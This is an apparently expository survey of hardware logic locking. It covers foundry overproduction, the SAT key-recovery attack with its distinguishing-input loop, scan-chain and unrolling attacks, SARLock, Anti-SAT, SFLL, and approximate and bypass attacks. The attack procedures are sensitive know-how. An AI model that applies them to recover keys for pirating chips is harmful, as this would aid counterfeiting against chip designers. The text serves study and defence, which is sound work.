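Suppose the foundry makes 10,000 chips, of which 9,000 are good. It requests 10,000 keys, reports that 8,000 chips passed and sells the other 1,000 good ones. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, identify this as a flaw in active metering generally. Tehranipoor, one of the co-authors, concludes in his slides that EPIC and the added-state locks stop cloning but not overproduction. His conclusion favours his own group's alternative, but the reasoning is sound, because separate keys do not limit the foundry's surplus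 if it can get extra keys by claiming a low yield. The foundry could also sell chips that did fail, since they have been activated too.

Plaza and Markov demonstrate a further danger, an attack that uses the test inputs and correct outputs the foundry holds. It starts with a random key, flips one key bit at a time and keeps each change that brings the outputs closer to the correct ones. If it gets stuck, it restarts from another random key. The attacker can run it on a simulated netlist and does not need an unlocked chip.

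The attack found every 32-bit key when tried four times on each of ten benchmark circuits with randomly placed XOR key gates. With 64-bit keys, it succeeded in at least three of the four runs on nine circuits, and with 128-bit keys, it succeeded in at least one run on four circuits. A long key did not always help. On the largest circuit, which has almost 27,000 gates, the successful runs against a 128-bit key tried fewer than 500 candidates on average. The attack works because a key with more correct bits often produces fewer wrong outputs, so the number of errors can guide the search.

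### Locks that allow testing first

Plaza and Markov's remedy is a lock that doesn't affect the results of the factory's tests. A good chip passes them with any key, and a wrong key causes errors only on other inputs. The foundry can then test locked chips and send the good ones to a trusted site for activation.

To build such a lock, the designer looks for two wires, x and w, such that w is 1 whenever x is 1 during the factory test. Under those inputs, x AND w always equals x. The designer then simulates random inputs to confirm that the two can differ in normal use. In Plaza and Markov's example the values are:

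| Input | x | w | x AND w | Same as x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Test 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Test 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Random 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Random 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Random 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

A multiplexer controlled by a key bit then selects either x or x AND w. If the bit is wrong, the multiplexer selects the false signal, which causes errors on inputs like the first random one.

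In the ten benchmarks, between 34% and 86% of wires had at least one suitable partner. Sixty-four of these locks added 33% to the smallest circuit but only 0.5% to the largest. The tests still detected almost the same share of manufacturing faults. For most circuits, about 90% of faults produced the same outputs as in an unlocked chip, which helps engineers diagnose them.

An attacker can no longer use the test results to guide a search for the key, but Plaza and Markov accept that an attacker with an unlocked chip could compare outputs on other inputs. Another drawback is that a locked surplus chip passes the factory test by design, so a buyer who checks it only with the test inputs would think it works.

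### Secure split test

Secure split test also leaves chips locked during testing, but it hides the results from the foundry. The designer alone can tell which chips passed. The original 2013 version made the foundry wait for a separate test key for every chip, and the packaging plant had to do the same. Rahman and colleagues removed the waiting by sending results in batches:

1. Each chip generates a random number, stores it and outputs a copy encrypted with the designer's public key.
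2. The foundry tests the locked chips. The random number scrambles each chip's outputs differently, so the foundry cannot interpret them. It sends all the results and encrypted numbers to the designer.
3. The designer decrypts the numbers, works out what a good chip would have produced and tells the foundry which chips to package.
4. The designer sends the packaging plant a new random number that changes the scrambling. The plant tests the chips again and cannot simply resend the earlier results.
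5. The designer checks the new results and issues chip keys for the chips that pass.

There is no common key in this scheme. Each key gate is an XOR gate with two key inputs, and it leaves its signal unchanged only if both carry the same bit. One input receives a part of the chip's random number, T₁. The other receives T₂ XOR K, where T₂ is another part and K is the chip key. The two agree if

K = T₁ XOR T₂.

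If T₁ is 1011 and T₂ is 0110, the chip key is 1101. Another chip has different random numbers and needs a different key.

A foundry gains nothing here by reporting a good chip as faulty, because that chip never receives a key. It also cannot activate chips that fail. But ordinary test patterns do not reveal some properties, such as speed, so Tehranipoor suggests adding sensors that let the designer check them remotely. Plaza and Markov object to the cost of the remote testing infrastructure, the scrambling logic and the cryptography on the chip. The foundry also loses direct access to test results that it would normally use to improve its process.

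In *An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) combine split testing with a locking circuit meant to protect the owners of bought-in design blocks as well as the company that designs the whole chip.

### Activation at the foundry or at the designer's site

Activation at the foundry fits existing industry practice because chips can go straight from testing to distributors. The designer needs only a secure connection and a computer that issues keys. However, that computer must be available whenever the production line needs it, and anyone who stole the private master key could activate any number of chips. The designer also has to rely on the foundry's yield figures unless it uses a scheme like split test.

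If the designer activates chips at its own site, the foundry handles neither keys nor unlocked chips. The foundry gains nothing by under-reporting yield, because any chip it holds back stays locked. Plaza and Markov recommend this arrangement, together with locks that allow chips to be tested before activation. However, it adds a stage to the supply chain, because every chip has to travel to the designer's site to have its key loaded. Tehranipoor lists this return to a trusted facility as a drawback. A company with no factory may not want to run such a plant.

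Both cases still require trust. At the designer's site, the people who run the activation equipment must be trusted, and the standard attacker model assumes they are honest. Separate chip keys are still useful there because the foundry cannot unlock the surplus by buying one unlocked chip and copying its stored key.

### Demonstrations and products

Most of the evidence comes from design software. Alkabani and Koushanfar wanted to make test chips, but received a $500,000 quote for manufacture in a 65-nanometre process, so they simulated benchmark circuits instead. Plaza and Markov's results also come from benchmarks. But in a 2012 paper, Koushanfar described putting an added-state lock on a working video decoder, which she called the first hardware implementation of active metering that she knew of.

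That decoder ran on an FPGA, a chip whose logic can be configured after manufacture. The demonstration showed that the lock could work in real hardware with little extra chip area. It did not test whether a foundry could produce thousands of separately locked chips from one mask set, exchange keys for all of them and keep them working for years as their PUFs aged.

Government money supported much of the early research. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded both of the 2007 added-state schemes through its Trust in Integrated Circuits programme. Plaza and Markov wrote that companies that make chip-design software had long ignored the problem, but that major ones began to explore business opportunities in late 2013. Plaza and Markov did not name any products.

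Koushanfar's survey cites Intel's Pentium III processor as a mass-produced chip with a unique identity. Each one carried a serial number that software could read but that played no part in locking the chip. In 1999 consumer groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that websites could use the number to track people, even after users had disabled it. Intel dropped the feature from its next generation of processors. Customers may resist a chip that its designer could recognise and disable over the internet for similar reasons, since it would give the designer more power than the serial number did.

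## How the SAT attack recovers the key

Most activation schemes protect a common key, but an attacker who cannot intercept that key may still be able to compute it. *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015) describes an attack that computes the key from the locked netlist and an unlocked chip. According to *Logic Locking* (Guin and Subramanyan, 2019), the attack broke every method then known for locking combinational logic, which consists of gates without storage elements.

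The attack is named after satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. A SAT solver is a program that either finds such values or proves that none exist. Chip designers already use these solvers to check their circuits.

### Turning a circuit into a formula

To hand a circuit to a solver, the attacker gives every wire a variable and writes a few conditions for every gate. For the gate t = a AND b, the conditions are:

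- t is 0 or a is 1.
- t is 0 or b is 1.
- t is 1, or a is 0, or b is 0.

All three conditions hold only when t has the value that an AND gate would produce. An XOR gate needs four conditions. The formula for a whole circuit lists the conditions for all its gates, so its length grows in proportion to the circuit's size. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that is quick on every formula. But Guin and Subramanyan note that modern solvers regularly handle practical formulas with millions of variables.

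If the attacker fixes the input and output variables to values observed on an unlocked chip, the solver can search for key bits that fit. Guin and Subramanyan explain why finding a key that matches the chip's outputs for many random inputs is not enough. Two keys may agree on every input tried so far and differ on the next, so the attacker does not know when to stop. In the earlier circuit with two key bits, keys 00 and 10 give the same output whenever c is 1, so no number of inputs with c set to 1 would separate them.

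### Letting the solver choose the inputs

*High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (2022) describes a standard way to check whether two circuits behave alike. Engineers feed both circuits the same input and compare the outputs with XOR gates. The joined circuit is called a miter. They then use a solver to look for an input on which the outputs differ. If the solver proves that there is none, the circuits are equivalent.

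The SAT attack builds a miter from two copies of the same locked circuit and leaves both keys unknown. With L for the locked circuit, as before, it runs as follows:

1. The solver looks for an input X and two keys, KA and KB, such that L(KA, X) ≠ L(KB, X). Such an X is a distinguishing input.
2. The attacker applies X to the unlocked chip and reads the correct output, Y.
3. The attacker adds the conditions L(KA, X) = Y and L(KB, X) = Y to the formula. From then on, the solver can propose only keys that agree with this answer.
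4. The attacker repeats these steps until the solver proves that no distinguishing input remains.
5. The attacker drops the demand that the outputs differ and asks the solver for any key that meets all the conditions collected so far.

The two keys that the solver proposes in each round give different outputs for the same input. The chip gives only one output, so at least one of the keys must be wrong, and both may be. Every query is therefore guaranteed to remove at least one wrong key, as Ahmed and Shamsi (2026) point out in *On Oracle-Guided Random Circuit Learning via Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability*. A query usually removes many more, because the new condition also excludes every other key that gives the wrong output for that input.

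### Why any surviving key is correct

*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) writes down the set of keys that survive t queries. In the notation used here, where C is the original circuit, it is

Sₜ = {K : L(K, Xᵢ) = C(Xᵢ) for i = 1, …, t}.

The designer's key, K\*, is always in this set because it gives the right output on every input. Suppose the solver has proved that no input distinguishes any two keys in the set. Take any surviving key K and compare it with K\*. Since no input separates them,

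L(K, X) = L(K\*, X) = C(X) for every input X.

K therefore unlocks the circuit completely, even if it is not the key the designer chose. Several keys can survive this way, as with the back-to-back key gates described earlier, and the attacker can use any of them.

The attacker never has to test every input on the chip, because the solver's final proof covers the untested ones. The loop must end, since there are finitely many keys and each query rules out at least one. However, the number of queries can still be impractical, because in the worst case the attacker needs almost one per key.

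### The attack on the two-bit circuit

The earlier example computes t = (a AND b) XOR k1 and then y = (t OR c) XOR k2. It has four possible keys, and the correct one is 00. A run of the attack could go like this:

| Query | a b c | Chip's output | Keys removed | Keys left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 | 01, 11 | 00, 10 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 | 0 | 10 | 00 |

Only one key is left, so the solver finds no further distinguishing input and the attack ends. Two queries have settled four keys.

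The solver might have started with 0 0 0 instead. The chip's output, 0, would then have ruled out keys 01 and 10, leaving 00 and 11. Those two keys give the same output whenever c is 0, so the solver would have had to choose an input with c = 1 next, and the chip's output would have ruled out 11. The attack takes two queries on this circuit whichever input comes first, because the solver only picks inputs that distinguish between remaining keys.

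*A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (Thornton, 2026) measures an attacker's remaining uncertainty as the base-2 logarithm of the number of surviving keys. In the example, this uncertainty falls from two bits to one and then to zero. Thornton computed it exactly for 70 locked circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of hardware-security benchmarks. After a set of queries, the remaining uncertainty was below the advertised key length in all 70 circuits.

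### Results on benchmark circuits

Subramanyan and his co-authors tested six published locking proposals and found all six vulnerable. They recovered working keys for 418 of 441 locked circuits (95%). They also presented a "partial-break" algorithm that can reveal some key bits when the full attack does not finish.

*Complexity Analysis of the SAT Attack on Logic Locking* (Zhong and Guin, 2022) lists the key sizes and the number of rounds for six of the 2015 circuits. All six use strong logic locking, in which the key gates interfere with one another.

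| Circuit | Key bits | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| c432 | 80 | 24 |
| c880 | 192 | 76 |
| c1355 | 137 | 29 |
| c1908 | 220 | 110 |
| c3540 | 167 | 40 |
| c5315 | 231 | 55 |

The original program also applied two fixed inputs at the start, one all 0s and one all 1s, and its last round produced no query, so it made one more query than the number of rounds. By comparison, *Threats on Logic Locking* calculates that trying every key with every input on a small circuit with 20 inputs and 80 key bits would take 2¹⁰⁰ trials.

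The success rate depends on the choice of circuits. Zhong and Guin report that the 2015 study left out c6288, a multiplier, because multipliers are inherently difficult for SAT solvers. The most resistant circuit in the study was c2670, a small circuit that resisted the attack because of its structure.

El Massad and colleagues had presented a very similar attack three months earlier, in February 2015, in *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging*. It targeted camouflaged circuits, where the unknowns are gate functions instead of key bits. *Hardware Security*, an NYU research group's web page, credits this paper with proposing the SAT attack.

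Earlier researchers had argued that a well-chosen set of camouflaged gates would take an attacker thousands of years to identify. El Massad and colleagues used the same benchmark circuits, chose the gates in the same way and identified them in minutes. To explain this, they introduced the discriminating set, which *IC Decamouflaging* (El Massad, 2017) defines as a set of inputs on which every incorrect assignment of gate functions produces at least one output that differs from the chip's. For realistic circuits, these sets were surprisingly small.

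The same paper shows that the two problems an attacker has to solve are NP-complete and co-NP-complete, which means they are hard in the worst case. The formulas that come from ordinary circuits can be much easier, so this hardness did not help the defender. That undermines the similar argument made for EPIC.

### Why so few queries are enough

Zhong and Guin followed what the solver learns from each answer. One of their examples is a four-input AND circuit with three key gates:

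y = (((a AND b) XOR k1) AND ((c AND d) XNOR k2)) XOR k0

The correct key, written k0k1k2, is 001. Once the attacker knows the input and output, the circuit becomes an equation in which only the key bits are unknown.

| a b c d | Chip's output | Equation | Keys left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 | 1 | NOT k0 = (NOT k1) AND k2 | 001, 100, 110, 111 |
| 1 1 0 1 | 0 | k0 = (NOT k1) AND (NOT k2) | 001, 100 |
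| 0 1 1 1 | 0 | k0 = k1 AND k2 | 001 |

Each equation rules out half of the remaining keys, even though no answer by itself reveals any key bit. If every query did this, finding an n-bit key would take n queries instead of 2ⁿ.

Some answers remove far more than half of the remaining wrong keys. When an OR gate outputs 0, both of its inputs must be 0, so the solver can treat the logic feeding each input as a separate, smaller problem. An output of 1 is less informative because three input combinations could have produced it. In an example with four key bits and an OR gate at the output, an answer of 1 removed two of the 15 wrong keys, and an answer of 0 then removed the other 13. For AND gates, an output of 1 is the more informative one.

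Circuits with many outputs are easier to attack because one query can show the effect of a key bit in several places. When Zhong and Guin added a second output that also depended on k2, the attack found the three-bit key in two queries. The effect was also large on real benchmarks. The attack took 76 rounds on the whole of c880, which has 32 outputs and was locked with a 192-bit key, but 80 rounds when they extracted only the logic behind one output and locked it with a 50-bit key.

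They then locked single-output sections of standard benchmark circuits, adding one XOR or XNOR key gate at a time and running the attack at each key size. The number of rounds grew roughly linearly with key length, but unevenly. On a section of c432, a 76-bit key took 138 rounds and a 77-bit key took only 98, because the extra gate led the solver to more informative inputs. On two sections, the unevenness remained after they averaged over 100 runs with different random seeds.

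Zhong and Guin's conclusion that the attack can break any locking scheme in a number of rounds proportional to key size is too broad. They found this linear relationship in small circuits with ordinary key gates, and they accept in the same paper that some later locks force the plain attack to use exponentially many queries.

The circuit z = (p XOR k1) AND (q XOR k2), used earlier to illustrate strong logic locking, shows how that can happen. For each input, exactly one of the four keys makes z equal to 1. If the chip outputs 1, the attacker has the key, but an output of 0 rules out only one key. With two key bits the attack needs at most three queries. For N key bits that meet in a similar tree of AND gates, Guin and Subramanyan put the average at 2ᴺ/2, or about half a million queries for twenty key bits. They found such a tree in c2670, which explains its resistance, and later designers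 built the structure into their locks on purpose.

The attack quickly broke the other circuits locked with interfering key gates, so interference alone does not stop it. To resist the attack, a circuit must combine the key bits so that nearly every answer is uninformative, and the bits must have no other path to an output.

### What the attacker needs from the chip

The attack needs the locked netlist and an unlocked chip, both of which the attacker has under the standard attacker model. The chip must stay available throughout, because each input depends on the chip's earlier outputs. The attack gives a foundry the common key, which may not activate surplus chips that require their own chip keys.

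The attack described so far applies to combinational logic. Real chips are sequential, so their outputs also depend on bits stored in flip-flops from earlier clock cycles. Attackers can get around this by using scan chains, which connect the flip-flops in a line in test mode so that a tester can shift in any values, run the chip for one cycle and shift out the results. Each flip-flop then gives the attacker one more input to set and one more output to read, and the logic between the flip-flops behaves as a combinational circuit.

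If a scan chain has 1,000 flip-flops and shifts 100 million bits per second, the attacker can make about 100,000 queries a second. At that rate, all the queries for c880 would take less than a millisecond, and the solver takes up nearly all of the attack's running time.

### Attempts to block the scan chain

A designer can disable the scan port after testing, but then engineers cannot use it to diagnose chips that customers return. Several schemes instead keep the port and lock the scan chain. Gates controlled by a secret key flip or rearrange the bits as they move along the chain, so someone without the key cannot tell what they have loaded or interpret what comes out. The key is fixed in static schemes but changes while the chip is in use in dynamic ones.

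*ScanSAT* (2019) presents an attack on scan locking with either a fixed or a changing key. The locking gates in the scan chain appear in the netlist like any others, so an attacker can model them as extra locked logic and use the solver to find their key as well. If the key changes but a circuit in the netlist generates the changes from a fixed secret value, the solver can look for that value instead. The tests covered three published schemes with 128-bit scan keys on four benchmark circuits, the largest with 231,320 gates and 6,642 scan flip-flops.

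Random errors are harder for the attacker to handle. Ahmed and Shamsi discuss a scheme in which an unlocked chip randomly flips some output bits when someone reads it in scan mode. One wrong output can make the solver discard the correct key. If each bit flips with probability exactly one half, the outputs carry no information, and the attacker is no better off than someone without an unlocked chip.

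When errors are less likely, the attacker can repeat a query and take the most common answer. Ahmed and Shamsi also developed an attack that accounts for the randomness, but its basic version performed poorly on circuits of more than a few tens of gates. They sped it up by choosing the queries with faster methods and calling the slow solver only once, at the end. Random outputs therefore seem a better obstacle than a locked scan chain, though they also interfere with legitimate testing of unlocked chips.

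### Attacks without scan access

An attacker without scan access can still use the chip's ordinary inputs and outputs over several clock cycles, through a method called unrolling. The attacker copies the circuit once per cycle and connects the stored bits of each copy to the next, which turns five cycles of a sequential circuit into one combinational circuit about five times as large. The solver then looks for a distinguishing sequence of inputs. *Reverse Engineering Camouflaged Sequential Circuits Without Scan Access* (2017) applied the idea to camouflaged chips. *On SAT-Based Attacks On Encrypted Sequential Logic Circuits*, by Kasarabada, Chen and Vemuri, tested the attack on locked circuits without test access, which defenders had assumed it needed.

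The attacker must choose how many cycles to unroll. With too few, a wrong key may look correct because its errors have not yet reached an output. *Fun-SAT* (2021) estimates the number by simulation. It measures how often wrong keys corrupt the outputs over one cycle, two cycles and so on, and stops when the rate settles. For s38584, a benchmark with about 19,000 gates and a 48-bit key, the rate settled at five cycles. The attack on the unrolled circuit then found the key in 507 seconds.

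Unrolling weakens the guarantee of correctness. When no distinguishing sequence of five cycles remains, the surviving keys are proven correct only for the first five cycles after the chip starts. A designer can exploit this by making a wrong key cause errors only after a very long sequence of states. If the first error appeared after a million cycles, the attacker would need a million copies of the circuit, far beyond any result reported here. But delaying errors that long also makes a surplus chip with a wrong key more usable, unless the later errors are severe.

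### Large circuits and slow solvers

The attack can be slow even with few queries, because each query adds two copies of the locked circuit to the formula, with the known input filled in. For a circuit of 20,000 gates, 100 queries add 200 copies, or four million gates before the solver simplifies them. *An Efficient SAT-Attack Algorithm Against Logic Encryption* identifies this growth as the reason the original attack sometimes takes a huge amount of computing time, and proposes a different algorithm to reduce it.

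Other circuits are slow to attack because the solver needs a long time to prove that no distinguishing input remains. Zhong and Guin attacked the largest single-output section of c6288, the multiplier left out of the 2015 experiments. With a 45-bit key, the solver found all 41 queries in 18 seconds, then took 1,112 seconds to complete the proof. The proof generally took more than 90% of the total time. Zhong and Guin suggest that future locks should make every query as hard to find as the proof is to complete.

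c6288 is less well protected than the total attack time suggests. After the last query, every key that fits the answers is already correct, and the attack has only to prove this. An overproducing foundry does not need that proof. It could test such a key in a simulation or on a chip, though it would not be certain that the key was correct.

With scan access, an attacker needs to model only the logic that the key affects, so the size of the whole chip is a poor guide to the difficulty of an attack. A designer who locks a few small blocks to save area leaves the attacker with a small problem. Locking or camouflaging a large share of the gates slows the attack considerably. *Spin-Orbit Torque Devices for Hardware Security* (2019) tested camouflaged gates built from an experimental magnetic device. When these replaced at least 20% of the gates, the SAT attack solved only one of the benchmarks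 within 48 hours. With every gate camouflaged, it also failed in runs of 240 hours.

Those runs tested one attack program on one set of hardware, and an attacker with a valuable target could spend months on it or use a better solver. The experiments also assume an unusual device in place of ordinary transistors. There is even less evidence about locks on full commercial designs because, as Hu, Beerel and Nuzzo observe, researchers usually test attacks and defences on small benchmark circuits.

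## Locks designed to resist the SAT attack

A designer can slow the SAT attack by forcing it to make more queries or by making each solver call take longer. Most locks that appeared soon after the 2015 attack increase the number of queries, using trees of AND gates like the one that protected the c2670 benchmark.

### SARLock

Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, in *SARLock*, presented a lock in which each query removes at most one wrong key. The designer leaves the original circuit as it is and adds a comparator, which checks whether the input equals the key. If they are equal, an XOR gate flips the circuit's output. Another block, the mask, cancels the flip when the key is the correct one, K\*. The locked circuit computes

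L(K, X) = C(X) XOR F(K, X),

where F is 1 if X = K and K ≠ K\*, and 0 otherwise.

The table applies this to the earlier circuit y = (a AND b) OR c, with 100 as the correct key.

| a b c | Correct output | Only key that gives a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 000 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 001 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 010 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 011 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 110 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 111 |

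Trying the input 000 on an unlocked chip rules out only the key 000, so the attacker needs seven queries to remove seven wrong keys. An n-bit key takes 2ⁿ − 1 queries. At the earlier rate of 100,000 queries a second, the queries for a 64-bit key would take almost six million years. The lock also adds little circuitry. Chakraborty and colleagues count k + 1 XOR or XNOR gates and 2k + 1 AND gates for a k-bit key, so each extra bit adds three gates and doubles the number of queries.

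The drawback is that each wrong key gives a wrong output on only one input. With 64 bits, that is one input in 18 billion billion. A circuit that received a billion random inputs a second would make a mistake about once every 585 years. A foundry could therefore load any key into a surplus chip and sell it. Even an unactivated chip would work almost perfectly unless something other than the lock disabled it.

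The inventors therefore proposed combining SARLock with ordinary key gates and scrambling the two keys together. The ordinary key gates make most wrong keys fail often, while SARLock is supposed to keep the number of queries exponential.

### Anti-SAT

Xie and Srivastava (2016), in *Mitigating SAT Attack on Logic Locking*, proposed a block with two n-bit keys, K₁ and K₂, and two copies of a function g:

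Y = g(X XOR K₁) AND NOT g(X XOR K₂).

When Y is 1, it flips a wire in the original circuit. If K₁ and K₂ are equal, the two halves of the formula contradict each other and Y is always 0, so every key with equal halves is correct. If K₁ and K₂ differ and g is an n-input AND gate, Y is 1 for exactly one input. For example, with K₁ = 00 and K₂ = 01, only the input 11 gives a wrong result.

The number of queries depends on p, the number of inputs for which g gives 1. For any X, Y is 1 for p values of K₁ combined with 2ⁿ − p values of K₂, so one query removes at most p(2ⁿ − p) wrong keys. There are 2²ⁿ − 2ⁿ wrong keys in total. Removing them all takes at least

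(2²ⁿ − 2ⁿ) / (p(2ⁿ − p))

queries, which is 2ⁿ when p = 1. Since the whole key has 2n bits, a 128-bit Anti-SAT key requires about as many queries as a 64-bit SARLock key.

This bound assumes that the attacker has to rule out every wrong key, but finding one correct key is enough. Zhong and Guin showed that a suitable constraint on the key cuts the attack on Anti-SAT to a single query. For instance, if K₁ is fixed at all 0s, every wrong K₂ gives a wrong result on the same input, all 1s, so one query removes them all. The same kind of constraint reduced the attack on CAS-Lock, a related scheme, to a number of queries proportional to key length.

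### Stripped-functionality locking

SARLock and Anti-SAT leave the original circuit intact, so an attacker who can find the added block in the netlist can remove it. In stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL), the designer changes the original circuit to give wrong outputs on some protected inputs, then adds a restore unit that corrects those outputs when it receives the right key.

The simplest version, also known as TTLock, protects one input, whose value is the correct key, K\*. The altered circuit flips its output when the input X = K\*, and the restore unit flips it again when X matches the entered key, K. The two flips cancel if the key is correct, but a wrong key gives wrong outputs at both K\* and K. In the three-input example, the key 011 would give wrong outputs for 100 and 011. A query with the input 100 would remove every wrong key at once, but the attacker does not know which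 input to try.

A designer can protect more inputs to increase output corruption. The variant SFLL-HD protects all inputs that differ from a k-bit key in exactly h bits. If N is the number of such inputs, Chakraborty and colleagues give the output error rate as N / 2ᵏ and the resistance to the SAT attack as k minus log₂ N, with the logarithm rounded up. Resistance of s bits means roughly 2ˢ queries. For a 64-bit key, these formulas give:

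| h | Protected inputs | Resistance | Share of inputs with wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 bits | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 8 | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 31 bits | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16 | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 15 bits | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 32 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3 bits | 10% |

According to Chakraborty and colleagues, SFLL was the first logic lock that researchers demonstrated in manufactured silicon. The chip was a microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M0 processor. The researchers used TTLock and ordinary key gates to lock its program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. Wrong keys made programs halt. The ordinary key gates may explain much of this effect, because TTLock alone would change very few outputs.

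### The trade-off between corruption and queries

Liu, Zuzak and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact*, proved that every lock faces a trade-off between how often wrong keys cause errors and how many queries the SAT attack needs. The trade-off appears in a table with a row for each input, a column for each wrong key and a mark for every wrong output. The average share of marks in a column is how often a wrong key fails, and the average share in a row is the fraction of wrong keys that one input can rule out. These averages are equal because they count the same marks. If this share is γ, an average query removes at most a fraction γ of the wrong keys, so the attack needs at least 1/γ queries on average. The result describes average inputs, and a solver may find inputs that rule out more keys.

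A separate calculation gives an upper limit on the attacker's work. Suppose that every bad key gives a wrong output on at least a fraction e of inputs, and that the attacker tries q random inputs on an unlocked chip. One bad key matches all the answers with probability at most (1 − e)^q, which is no more than exp(−eq). A k-bit lock has at most 2ᵏ bad keys, so the chance that any of them survives is at most

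2ᵏ × exp(−eq).

To bring this below d, the attacker needs about

q = (k ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / e

queries. For a 128-bit key and a 1% chance of failure (d = 0.01), the results are:

| Smallest error rate of a bad key (e) | Random queries needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 187 |
| 1% | about 9,300 |
| One in a million | 93 million |
| One in 2⁶⁴ | 1.7 × 10²¹ |

About 9,300 queries are therefore enough to break a lock with a 128-bit key if every wrong key fails on 1% of inputs, and they take a tenth of a second through the scan chain described earlier. A longer key helps little, since doubling it to 256 bits only about doubles the number of queries. But the formula leaves out the time the solver needs to find a key that fits all the answers, which could be very long.

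The calculation also works if the attacker draws inputs from the chip's normal workload instead of choosing them uniformly. A key that survives would then probably fail on less than a fraction e of that workload. This is a problem for locks designed to concentrate their errors on the inputs where errors do the most damage.

Liu and colleagues propose such a lock, Strong Anti-SAT, in the same paper. The designer picks m critical inputs that are important to the application, and each wrong key corrupts the output for at least one of them. If the solver chooses distinguishing inputs at random, the expected number of queries is (2ⁿ + m)/2, which is still exponential. But the critical inputs together rule out every wrong key, so an attacker who tried those m inputs first would need no others. If they are important because normal software uses them often, running that software would be a good way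 to find them.

### Attacks that accept a nearly correct key

An overproducing foundry can tolerate rare errors, so it does not need to run the SAT attack until only correct keys remain. It can instead use AppSAT, short for approximate SAT attack. As *Generalized SAT-Attack-Resistant Logic Locking* (2019) describes it, the attacker pauses the SAT attack at intervals, tries random inputs on the unlocked chip and adds the answers to the formula. If the current key gives wrong outputs on less than a chosen share of these inputs, the attack stops and returns that key.

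This defeats the combination of SARLock and ordinary key gates. Keys with wrong ordinary bits often give wrong outputs, so the solver quickly rules them out. If each part has 64 key bits, up to 2⁶⁴ keys with the right ordinary bits remain. Only one is the exact key, but each of the others gives a wrong output on just one input.

Shen and Zhou, in *Double DIP*, get the same result with a different stopping rule. Their solver looks only for inputs that can remove at least two wrong keys. Each query removes only one wrong SARLock key, so the search ends once the ordinary key bits are determined. In their tests, the attack took few queries and returned a key that worked on all but one or a very few inputs. It can take about as many queries as the plain SAT attack if several settings of the ordinary key bits are correct, but Shen and Zhou show that it remains efficient if the attacker can separate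 the ordinary key bits from the SARLock bits.

### The bypass attack

An attacker can get a fully correct circuit by keeping a wrong key and repairing its few errors. In the bypass attack (Xu and Shakya, 2017), the attacker picks two wrong keys and uses a solver to find the inputs on which they give different outputs. For SARLock there are only two such inputs, and the attacker tries both on an unlocked chip to see which key fails on which input. The attacker then keeps one of the keys and adds a small circuit that detects the input on which that key fails and flips the output back.

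For a circuit with 64 inputs and one affected output, the repair takes 64 XNOR gates, 63 AND gates and one XOR gate. Xu and Shakya applied the attack to SARLock, Anti-SAT and the combination of SARLock with ordinary key gates, and reported that it ran quickly and added little area or delay across their benchmarks. The repair circuit grows with the number of input patterns it has to correct. A designer can make it impractically large by having wrong keys corrupt the output for more patterns, but this makes the lock easier to break with the SAT attack.

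*SAT‐based Bit‐flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions* describes an attack on combined locks that flips key bits to separate the two groups. It then uses the ordinary SAT attack on one group and a bypass on the other. An overproducing foundry would have to change the masks to add a repair circuit, but for most uses it could leave the errors uncorrected.

### Whether a neural network would notice

Liu and colleagues tested how much such errors matter to real software. They simulated a 32-bit 80386 processor, locked its multiplier with SFLL and gave it nearly correct keys. On inputs that the key would corrupt, the simulated multiplier returned random results. They ran nine general-purpose programs, as well as neural networks for five image-recognition tasks. For the most error-tolerant tasks, accuracy fell visibly only when the lock was so weak that the SAT attack could break it in about 1,000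 queries, which takes minutes.

They did not test a modern AI chip, so its behaviour must be inferred. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ multiplications a second and a wrong key corrupts one pair of 32-bit numbers out of the 2⁶⁴ possible pairs. If the inputs were random, the chip would make one mistake about every five hours. A neural network adds up many products to compute each value, so one wrong product would usually have no visible effect.

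Many AI calculations use 16-bit numbers, which have only 2³² possible pairs. The same chip would then produce about 230,000 wrong products a second, or one in every four billion products. Real data are far from random, so the bad pair might occur much more or less often than this. A trained network would probably tolerate errors at that rate, although one that turned a small number into an enormous one could spoil a training run. Shorter numbers also weaken the lock, because an attacker making 100,000 queries a second could try all 2³² pairs in about 12 hours.

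A lock in the control logic could do more damage, since one wrong output there might halt the chip. The designer would need the error to be triggered by an input rare enough for the attacker's queries to miss but common enough to make the chip a nuisance to use. A crash once a day might meet both conditions, but the user could restart the machine and resume from saved work.

### Making each solver call slow

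A lock that slows the solver can have high output corruption, because it does not depend on uninformative answers. Some designers add loops, in which a gate's output eventually feeds back into its own input. The original SAT attack assumes a circuit without loops. Chakraborty and colleagues describe CycSAT, an attack that adds conditions to the formula so that the solver returns only keys that break the loops or leave them harmless. Roshanisefat, Mardani Kamali and Sasan (2018) claim in *SRCLock* that well-designed loops make the attack exponentially hard. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, SRCLock does this by creating so many possible loops that CycSAT needs an exponential number of conditions.

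Full-Lock hides how a group of wires connects to the rest of the circuit by sending them through a network of switches. Three key bits control whether each switch swaps its two signals and whether it inverts either of them. Such networks produce formulas that are slow to solve. With 64 wires there are 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, possible orders.

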